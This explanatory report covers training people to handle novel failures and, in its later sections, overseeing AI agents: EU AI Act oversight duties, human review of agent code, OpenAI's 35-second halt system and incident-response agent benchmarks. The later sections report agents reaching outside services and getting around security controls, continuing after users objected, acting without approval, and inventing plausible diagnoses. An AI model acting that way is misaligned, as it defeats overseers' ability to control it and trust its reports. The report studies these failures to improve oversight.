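Some trainers teach pilots a general routine they can use whatever has happened, which is meant to stop them from acting on the first idea that comes to mind when they are surprised. The European aviation regulator commissioned a study of such training from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), which worked with the airline KLM. In the routine from NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018), pilots first deal with the aircraft if it needs immediate attention. They then push their backs into the seat, breathe deeply, relax their muscles and ask how their colleague is. Next, they say aloud what they see, hear, feel and smell before deciding what it means.

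The researchers taught 44 KLM pilots the routine in a classroom and a simulator. Instructors watched 19 of them handle an emergency both before and after the training. Among those 19, the number who called out observations before interpreting them rose from 8 to 16, the only statistically significant change in how the pilots handled the event. The study had no comparison group, the emergencies before and after training were different, and the researchers usually stopped a scenario before the pilots had finished making decisions. So the study shows that pilots can learn the routine in an afternoon, but not that it leads to better decisions.

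In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) tested that with a similar routine called COOL. The letters stand for calm down, observe, outline (say what the problem might be) and lead (make a plan and carry it out). Twelve airline pilots learned COOL, and another 12 practised the same flights without it. All then flew alone through four emergencies. The researchers had listed the sensible actions in each.

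| Part of the task | With COOL | Without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| Diagnosis | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Later decisions | 59.6% | 34.4% |

The figures are the average share of the researchers' criteria that pilots met. Pilots with COOL made better decisions, such as flying higher to leave a margin for error, even though they were no better at finding the cause. In one emergency, a piece of cargo broke loose and slid towards the tail, forcing the nose up. None of the 24 pilots worked this out, but those with COOL more often took precautions against it happening again. Taking precautions without knowing the cause resembles the logic of symptom-based procedures.

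The routine had a serious drawback. The researchers had told pilots to control the aircraft before starting COOL, and all had agreed. Yet in the cargo emergency, five of the eight COOL pilots with usable recordings began calling out their instruments before they had brought the nose back down. They may have been unusually keen to use the routine because they knew the experiment was about it. Even so, pilots can start a routine meant to prevent hasty action too soon, which could be fatal in a stall close to the ground.

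Some pilots had found COOL too much extra work, which led to a simpler version, Aviate-Breathe-Check, that puts flying first. *Easy as ABC* describes a test of this routine with 25 airline pilots. Shortening a routine may also make it easier to use in service. In Halldale's *First Look*, a trade-press account, several pilots called one method too long, and pilots used the steps for sitting back and relaxing the muscles less than the other steps.

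An operator also has to notice when to use the routine. NLR sent its pilots a questionnaire two months later, and 18 replied. Half had been startled or surprised since, but only one of them had used the technique to control their emotions during the event. Seven of the 18 had used it in other circumstances and found it calming. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* method also lists difficulty recognising startle and surprise as a barrier. A person still absorbed in the wrong explanation may not feel surprised enough to stop and use the routine.

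### A routine for finding faults

The Dutch navy tried teaching a general strategy for finding faults, after researchers had watched how its technicians looked for them (Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo, 2000, *Cognitive Task Analysis and Innovation of Training*). Trainees learned to describe the problem, list possible causes, test them and check the repair. They also learned to see a piece of equipment as a set of functions, each of which divides into smaller ones.

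This division saves a lot of searching. Suppose a radar has 64 components, grouped into four blocks of four units with four components each. A technician who can check whether a block works needs at most three checks to find the faulty block, three more for the unit and three for the component, or nine in total. Testing the components one at a time may take 63. The method works for a component that has never failed before, because the technician doesn't have to recognise the symptom.

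Technicians trained this way solved about twice as many malfunctions as those from the traditional course, and took less time to do it. Their training was also shorter. This is among the most encouraging results in the field because it came from real trainees learning their own job. The method combines a procedure with structural understanding, so its success doesn't settle which of the two matters more. The general rules in the Swiss experiment, by contrast, came without a better understanding of the system.

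The routine misses faults between two blocks that each work properly. NATS's engineers faced such a fault, and checking each system by itself would have found little wrong. The search is also slower when two components have failed, and a fire or a falling water level may not leave time for nine checks. The technicians could take broken equipment out of use while they worked on it, which an airliner's crew can't do with the aircraft.

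### Rehearsed outages

Computing companies can practise on the real system or a close copy of it. Google runs large disaster exercises in which it deliberately disables services or declares an office unreachable. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers can respond. In a simpler role-playing exercise, which Google's engineers call the Wheel of Misfortune, a colleague describes the symptoms of an outage and the trainee says which graphs to open and what to do next.

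These exercises fit several of the findings above because the faults vary, the engineer doesn't know which is coming, and mistakes are acceptable as long as somebody can stop the exercise. They also restore some of the practice that Bainbridge argues people lose when automation is reliable. And they test the runbook together with the engineer. If the steps depend on a dashboard that goes down with the database, the team finds out before a real outage.

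Companies have published detailed accounts of how they run such exercises but very little evidence that participants become better at handling new failures. Many exercises lead to repairs of the system, so a later fall in outages could come from better software. A company could separate the effect of training from the effect of repairs with a fairly inexpensive experiment. It could randomly assign half of its new on-call engineers to monthly exercises, give the others the same number of hours to study runbooks, and after six months compare how quickly the two groups handle faults that neither has seen.

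With monthly exercises, each engineer in a team of eight also leads only about once every eight months. The others learn by watching, which may help them less. The organisers can surprise the engineer on duty, but they have to invent each fault, so they can only rehearse failures that they have thought of.

### When practice teaches the wrong response

Training can also do harm through negative transfer, in which something learned in one situation worsens performance in another. *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions* (Pennings, Landman and Groen, 2025) describes the crash of American Airlines flight 587 in New York in November 2001. Shortly after take-off, the plane hit turbulence from the aircraft ahead. The pilot flying pushed the rudder hard in both directions, which overstressed the tail until part of it broke off.

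The NTSB found that the design of the rudder controls and the airline's training had both contributed to the accident. The training included an unrealistic simulator exercise on this kind of turbulence. The exercise temporarily suppressed the effect of the pilot's controls, which the investigators said could have taught pilots to expect a violent upset and respond with large control movements. They could not establish what the pilot in the accident had learned from it.

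The risk is greatest when two situations look alike but work differently, because people see no sign that they should switch methods. For example, an engineer may practise restarting a database on a test copy that holds no customer orders. The screen and commands look the same on the live system, but restarting it loses any orders customers are placing at that moment. A realistic test copy would make this mistake more likely. An instructor who knows how the exercise differs from the real system can reduce the danger by pointing out the differences.

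Pennings and colleagues interviewed ten training experts, eight of them from aviation. The experts' main concerns included instructors' lack of such knowledge and time pressure, which leads to rushed training. The interviews can suggest possible causes of negative transfer but can't show how often it happens. The researchers found only about a dozen studies on the subject, mostly from settings that have little in common with a professional's work. An airline that adds surprises to its simulator sessions therefore has little research to help it judge which of them might teach a bad habit.

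### Forgetting and cost

Operators may go for years without a serious emergency, so a skill that fades within weeks is of limited use to them. Most of the experiments were too short to show whether skills fade this quickly. The tests of varied practice and of COOL came immediately after training. In the game with the mines, the groups differed on the day but not a week later. The Hull study, with its eight-month gap, is a rare exception.

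Repetition would probably help but is expensive, mainly because people in training aren't doing their jobs. NLR estimated that, for an airline with 3,000 pilots, developing its startle course and preparing instructors would cost about €0.9 million and the first round of training about €6.6 million. More than half of the €6.6 million would pay for replacing pilots while they train. After that, the airline would spend about €0.7 million a year.

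Whether this is worth paying depends on a number that nobody knows. NLR estimated the share of fatal accidents related to startle or surprise in two ways, and got 1% with one and 66% with the other. It assumed that training would prevent 35% of the related accidents, which would cut all fatal accidents by between 0.35% and 23%. (NLR gives 31% as the upper figure, but its own inputs multiply to 23%.)

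If the airline makes 250,000 flights a year, it should expect one fatal accident every ten years at the European rate NLR used, 0.4 per million flights. NLR puts the cost of a fatal accident at €223 million, which averages €22.3 million a year. The course would save about €78,000 of that a year on the low estimate and about €5.1 million on the high one. On the low estimate, the course wouldn't cover even its yearly cost unless it also prevented enough unnecessary diversions.

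Varied practice may be much cheaper. The two groups of Dutch pilots spent the same time in the simulator, so an airline could change the order of its exercises and tell pilots less in advance without buying more simulator hours. It would have to pay instructors to write more scenarios, and pilots would look worse during training. Regulators want standard tests, which makes unpredictable checks hard to arrange, but an airline can keep the check predictable and still vary the training before it.

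### How new were the test problems?

The word "novel" covers very different problems in these studies. Most of the tests fall within the first three of the four grades of novelty described earlier.

| Training | Newest problem in the tests | Grade of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Varied practice | Engine and rudder faults together, then a landing nobody had practised | Unforeseen combination |
| Error training | Computer tasks that needed a new or changed method | Unlisted problem of a known kind |
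| Reasons with steps | A variation on a medical procedure | Known task in an unfamiliar setting |
| COOL | Cargo sliding towards the tail | Unlisted fault of a known kind |
| Structured troubleshooting | Malfunctions in naval equipment | Probably an unlisted fault of a known kind |
| Rehearsed outages | Whatever the organisers invent | No published comparison |

The closest test of a broken assumption was an instrument that gave false readings. In the COOL experiment, a bird strike set off a false stall warning, and in another flight the airspeed reading drifted. Eleven of the 12 pilots in each group recognised the false warning, and six in each group responded to the drifting airspeed within two minutes. Varied practice also made no clear difference when the airspeed reading drifted. Pilots already learn about faults like these, so they aren't a severe test, but neither kind of training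 clearly improved people's ability to recognise false readings.

Researchers could build a harder test without inventing an unusual disaster. They could secretly change a simulator so that it no longer works as taught, then measure how long trainees keep trusting what they learned.

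## What changes when the automated system is an AI model?

Operators of AI models already face something like a simulator that someone has secretly changed, because the supplier can replace a model with a new version and what operators learned about the old one may no longer hold. They can't check a design drawing to see what changed, because nobody designed the model part by part.

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a program that contains billions of numbers. Engineers choose its general layout and training material, and an automatic process then adjusts the numbers to improve the output. An AI agent is such a model with tools that let it act, for example by sending emails or running commands. If an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints, no engineer has written the rule it uses to decide whether a complaint deserves a refund.

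### Inside the model and around it

Structural understanding of a model's internals would mean knowing how those numbers combine to produce a particular decision. Researchers can trace some of the calculations behind some answers, but an on-call engineer can't use their methods to find out within minutes why an agent has started approving bad refunds. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which may be easier to use, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide.

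Operators can know much more about a model's surroundings. Suppose the shop's refund agent starts paying people who have no valid complaint.

| Surroundings | In the shop | How this helps the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The agent reads customers' emails and the order database. | She can check whether either has changed, perhaps because prices now appear in pence. |
| Permissions | It can refund up to £200 per order and can't change prices. | She can rule out damage to the price list. |
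| Connected tools | The payment program accepts ten refunds a minute. | She can calculate the largest possible loss. |
| Ways to undo an action | Refunds wait 30 minutes before they go to the bank. | She can cancel the ones still waiting. |

The agent can pay out at most 10 × £200 = £2,000 a minute. If the operator stops it and cancels the waiting refunds within half an hour, the shop loses nothing. If she takes 45 minutes, the refunds from the first 15 have already gone out, and the shop loses up to £30,000. She can work this out without knowing why the agent went wrong.

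*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents are flexible by design, so no one can list all their possible sequences of actions and failures in advance. An agent with ten tools can use them in 10^5 = 100,000 different sequences in a five-step task, even before counting the inputs to each tool. This makes limits on permissions especially useful. Removing the tool that deletes files still leaves 9^5 = 59,049 sequences, far too many to check, but none of them uses that tool.

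OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment, meaning a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm during research. The company therefore restricts what its models can access and do, and trains its most advanced ones without live internet access.

Knowledge of the surroundings can also be wrong. After what it calls the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) alone to contain highly capable models. A shop's engineers could overlook a second route to the payment program, much as NATS's engineers did not know about a queue between two of their systems. A company that rents its model from a supplier also sees less of the surroundings than the supplier does.

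### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these needs into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit checks, critical infrastructure and medical devices. An agent that repairs an online shop's servers would probably fall outside these categories. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable overseers to do the following.

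| What overseers must be able to do | What this takes in practice |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies | Test results, and a sense of what normal operation looks like |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on its output | Some experience of being wrong about it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing what a score or recommendation means |
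| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Knowing where the output goes next and how to undo its effects |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Knowing what depends on it |

It is at least possible for an overseer to meet these demands with today's knowledge, because most of them concern the model's observed behaviour and its surroundings, and none requires understanding its internal calculations.

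It is unclear how well people must meet these oversight requirements. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without real judgement isn't an overseer, but that there is no agreed threshold for effective oversight. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects tests to range from simple checklists to experiments in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and researchers count the bad outputs they catch. A company could pass the checklist by showing that it has a stop button and a training course, but only the experiment would show whether overseers press the button when they should.

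The AI Act divides responsibility between the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and working context cause over-reliance. For example, an overseer who must approve 200 decisions in a morning may know about automation bias and still not have time to resist it.

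These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had come out.

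Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, regardless of when the remaining standards appear. It adds that high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a stricter rule for systems intended for public authorities. Some overseers may therefore work for years with systems that nobody had to design for oversight.

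### Do people catch an AI agent's mistakes?

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each used a coding agent to write six small functions. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

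They found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an employer couldn't have picked out the bad code by asking how sure they were.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that overseers need to understand the work the agent is doing more than they need familiarity with agents. If so, a short course on AI may not be enough to train them.

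A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. The tasks also differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

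The participants also improved, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. Between the halves, they saw how their first three solutions had actually performed. Everyone saw these results, so there was no comparison group to rule out practice alone as the reason for the gain. Those who fixed a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair, so telling people to take longer wouldn't necessarily help.

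These people reviewed short pieces of code, and their mistakes harmed nobody. There is little evidence from higher-stakes work. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. It attributes 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on overseeing AI for being either theory or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is one of these controlled studies, so an employer can't use it to estimate how many errors its own staff miss.

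The experiment casts doubt on awareness as a remedy. The participants had heard that passing the checks proved little, which is the kind of warning meant in Article 14, and they still missed most of the defects. A specific procedure might work better, such as running one example for every requirement before accepting the code, but this is a guess because nobody in the experiment had such a procedure.

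### Stopping a model without a diagnosis

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether overseers can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Stopping the system requires very little from the overseer because, like a symptom-based procedure in a nuclear plant, it works without anyone finding the cause.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job receives an identification number, which it must send with every request for model output. The program that runs the model checks with the central system whether that job still has permission. A halt order cancels the permission, so the next check fails and the model produces nothing more for that job. The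 delay can reach 35 seconds because the program stores recent permissions instead of checking with the central system every time. If the central system breaks down, all requests fail.

This design doesn't rely on the model to obey, which matters because agents sometimes don't. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 cases of failure with AI agents. In 42 of them, someone recognised the problem but an attempt to stop, override or hand over did not restore human control. In 25 of those, the agent carried on or made things worse after the user objected. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents ignore objections, but it does show that telling an agent to stop is a poor substitute for cutting off its output.

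OpenAI's system covers its research computers; the company has other ways to take down the models its customers use. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring program has decided to stop the job. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside service. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours, and 35 seconds is less than half of one per cent of that time.

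As a result, OpenAI reviewed its procedures for intervening. A fixed rule for when to halt could shorten the decision, because the reviewer would not need to understand the incident first. Suppose halting a harmless job wastes £1,000 of computing and letting a harmful one continue costs £100,000. Halting is then cheaper whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 1%. A reviewer can often judge that the risk is above 1% long before she understands what the agent is doing.

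However, if 99 alerts in 100 are false, the rule will make the company keep interrupting good work, and its staff may start looking for reasons to ignore the alarm.

### What stopping leaves unsolved

A halt order doesn't reverse what an agent has already done. Mediafax reports that OpenAI notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that had got around security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and that it expected its review of past activity to take months. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a milder-looking case, in which an agent from the software company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so that it blocked authorised users and let unauthorised ones in. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and stopping the agent then would not have repaired them. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

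The software around a model may also keep running after the model is stopped. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports that a halt order in OpenAI's system ends the model's output but leaves the job's own code running. In the online shop, refunds already in the queue would still go to the bank unless the operator cancelled them. To clean up, she needs a record of what the agent did and a way to undo each kind of action, and she has to know about both before the incident.

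Halting a model also affects the people and programs that depend on it. The Slovenian news report *Globalni izpad ChatGPT-ja* describes a ChatGPT outage in July 2026 that lasted about two hours and also affected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the connection through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. Nobody ordered that halt, but a deliberate one would affect customers in much the same way. A hospital or shop that can't work without the model has no safe state to fall back on, just as Waymo's stopped cars were individually safe but blocked the streets. Meeting Article 14's requirement for a halt "in a safe state" therefore depends partly on what the organisation has arranged for the hours afterwards, such as staff who can still process refunds by hand.

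If the operator halts an agent and then restarts it with the same data and permissions, it may repeat the failure. She can reduce its permissions without diagnosing the failure, but to restore full service she will eventually need either an explanation or a different model.

### AI agents that respond to outages

Companies also use AI models to find and repair faults in ordinary computer systems, because older automation runs fixed scripts, which handle only the conditions their authors anticipated. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* argues that an agent can instead reason about an ambiguous situation using the same logs and measurements as a human engineer. But it compares current agents to a newly hired engineer working on a single incident, because the agents start each incident without experience of the system.

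In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how such agents cope with unfamiliar faults. They built working copies of online services, broke them in 90 ways and asked agents to diagnose and repair them. Of the 90 problems, 34 came from earlier benchmarks and 43 involved similar faults in other applications or components. The other 13 were new kinds of failure, including disk errors, several faults at once, and overloads that continue after their trigger has gone. The table shows how often each agent got both the diagnosis and the repair right.

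| Agent and model | Problems from earlier benchmarks | Similar faults, new setting | New kinds of failure | New kinds of failure, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% | 10.3% |
| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% | 48.7% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 17.9% |
| Stratus, with Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% | 12.8% |

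The agents did about as well on similar faults in a new setting as on the older problems, which is real transfer, roughly comparable to handling an unlisted fault of a known kind. They did much worse on the new kinds of failure. For example, when a disk returned intermittent errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run and never proposed checking the disk. In the overload problems, agents found the trigger in the application but never found both of the conditions that together kept the overload going.

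Thirteen problems with three runs each make only 39 attempts. Claude Code succeeded in 11 of them without distractions and 19 with distractions, and irrelevant disturbances are unlikely to have improved its performance. The new failures were probably also harder, so difficulty rather than novelty may explain some of the drop. Clark and colleagues did not give the same problems to human engineers, who might also have struggled. The makers of these models have since released stronger ones, so the percentages probably understate what agents can do now.

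Agents often repaired a system without diagnosing it correctly. After a wrong diagnosis, the repair still succeeded in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the conditions, compared with 68% to 89% after a right one. Sometimes the agent matched a symptom to an action that happened to work, and sometimes it saw that the failure persisted and tried another idea. Stratus can undo a failed repair before the next attempt, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. Trying repairs until one works is a good way to handle a novel fault if every attempt is reversible, but it is dangerous if an attempt could do permanent damage, such as deleting customers' orders.

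A correct answer can also be partly luck. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) gave 11 models 754 cases covering 57 types of fault. The best score for identifying the cause was 78% on one application and 68% on the other. In about three cases in ten, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), which tested models on written incident reports, found that they often invented plausible causes. In one case the real cause was a configuration change in the program that distributes traffic, but the model attributed the incident to a general fault in a backend service or database, so an engineer who believed it would have started in the wrong place.

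### Results from companies that use them

The largest set of field results comes from Meta, where an agent described in *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has helped with several thousand incidents. It identified the exact cause in 45% of the cases that the researchers scored and gave a useful direction in 60%. Half the time, it offered a first useful hypothesis within seven minutes. With the agent's help, the time from detecting an incident to ending its effects was about 52% shorter, but the effort engineers spent before that point was only about 15% lower. Both comparisons are between groups of incidents that were not randomly assigned, so the incidents themselves may have differed.

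Diviner depends heavily on written knowledge. Meta's engineers turn past investigations into diagnostic checks, each with a named owner, and the agent chooses among them as evidence comes in. It uses past incidents to suggest causes to test, never as proof that the same cause has returned. It also distinguishes a failed search from one that found nothing, whereas a less careful agent may take the failure as evidence that a symptom is absent. The runbook is now something like a set of tests with reasons attached, which is closer to structural understanding than to a list of commands.

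Ghosh and colleagues do not report separate results for familiar and unseen failures. Their account of one group of incidents suggests that familiarity helps, because the agent began isolating the source within minutes only after engineers had reviewed several earlier incidents and filled gaps in its checks. *Incident Memory* (2026), a system that recommends actions from records of past incidents, works best when incidents recur and has difficulty with rare or mixed causes. Amazon's runbook assistant fits the same pattern. Its first comment on an incident typically arrived within 36 seconds, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, but its advice was generic when the cause was new.

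### Who should handle the novel case?

Many designers give AI the familiar incidents and leave the rest to people. Meta leaves all decisions about mitigation to its engineers. The drop in SREGym's results on new failures supports this division. So does the risk that a confident but false diagnosis may stop an engineer from looking further, which is less likely when the agent admits it has no answer. According to the Amazon study, people also tend to have a better sense of when to backtrack or abandon a wasteful line of investigation.

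People have not done that last part very well. Rasmussen observed that they seldom backtrack, and the chess players kept looking at the squares relevant to their first idea. This division of work also recreates Bainbridge's problem, because the agents would take over the everyday work that gives the engineers practice.

The opposing view is that agents have most to offer in novel failures. An agent can follow several hypotheses at once and read every relevant manual within seconds. It can also practise on far more faults than any person will meet. SREGym's parts allow 3,623 combinations of a fault and a component, not counting cases with several faults, and Clark and colleagues want to develop it into a training environment for agents. If such training works, a company's agent could be familiar with failures that none of its engineers have seen. In the meantime, human approval may add little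 protection, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study accepted many hidden defects.

Both views assume that somebody can tell early whether a failure is novel. The pilots who met a familiar stall in an unfamiliar setting could not always tell, and the agents in SREGym had a similar weakness. The agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and in several cases they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it. An agent instructed to hand novel failures to a person would have handed over few of these, because it would have taken them for ordinary ones.

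A company can more easily establish in advance whether an action can be undone. It could let an agent restart a program or move traffic by itself, whatever the fault, but require a person's approval before the agent deletes data or switches off a safeguard. In 60 of the 695 cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, an agent completed a consequential action without pausing for approval, which such a rule is meant to prevent. The person asked to approve the action still has to judge it, perhaps at night during an outage, which requires knowing what else depends on the data or safeguard.
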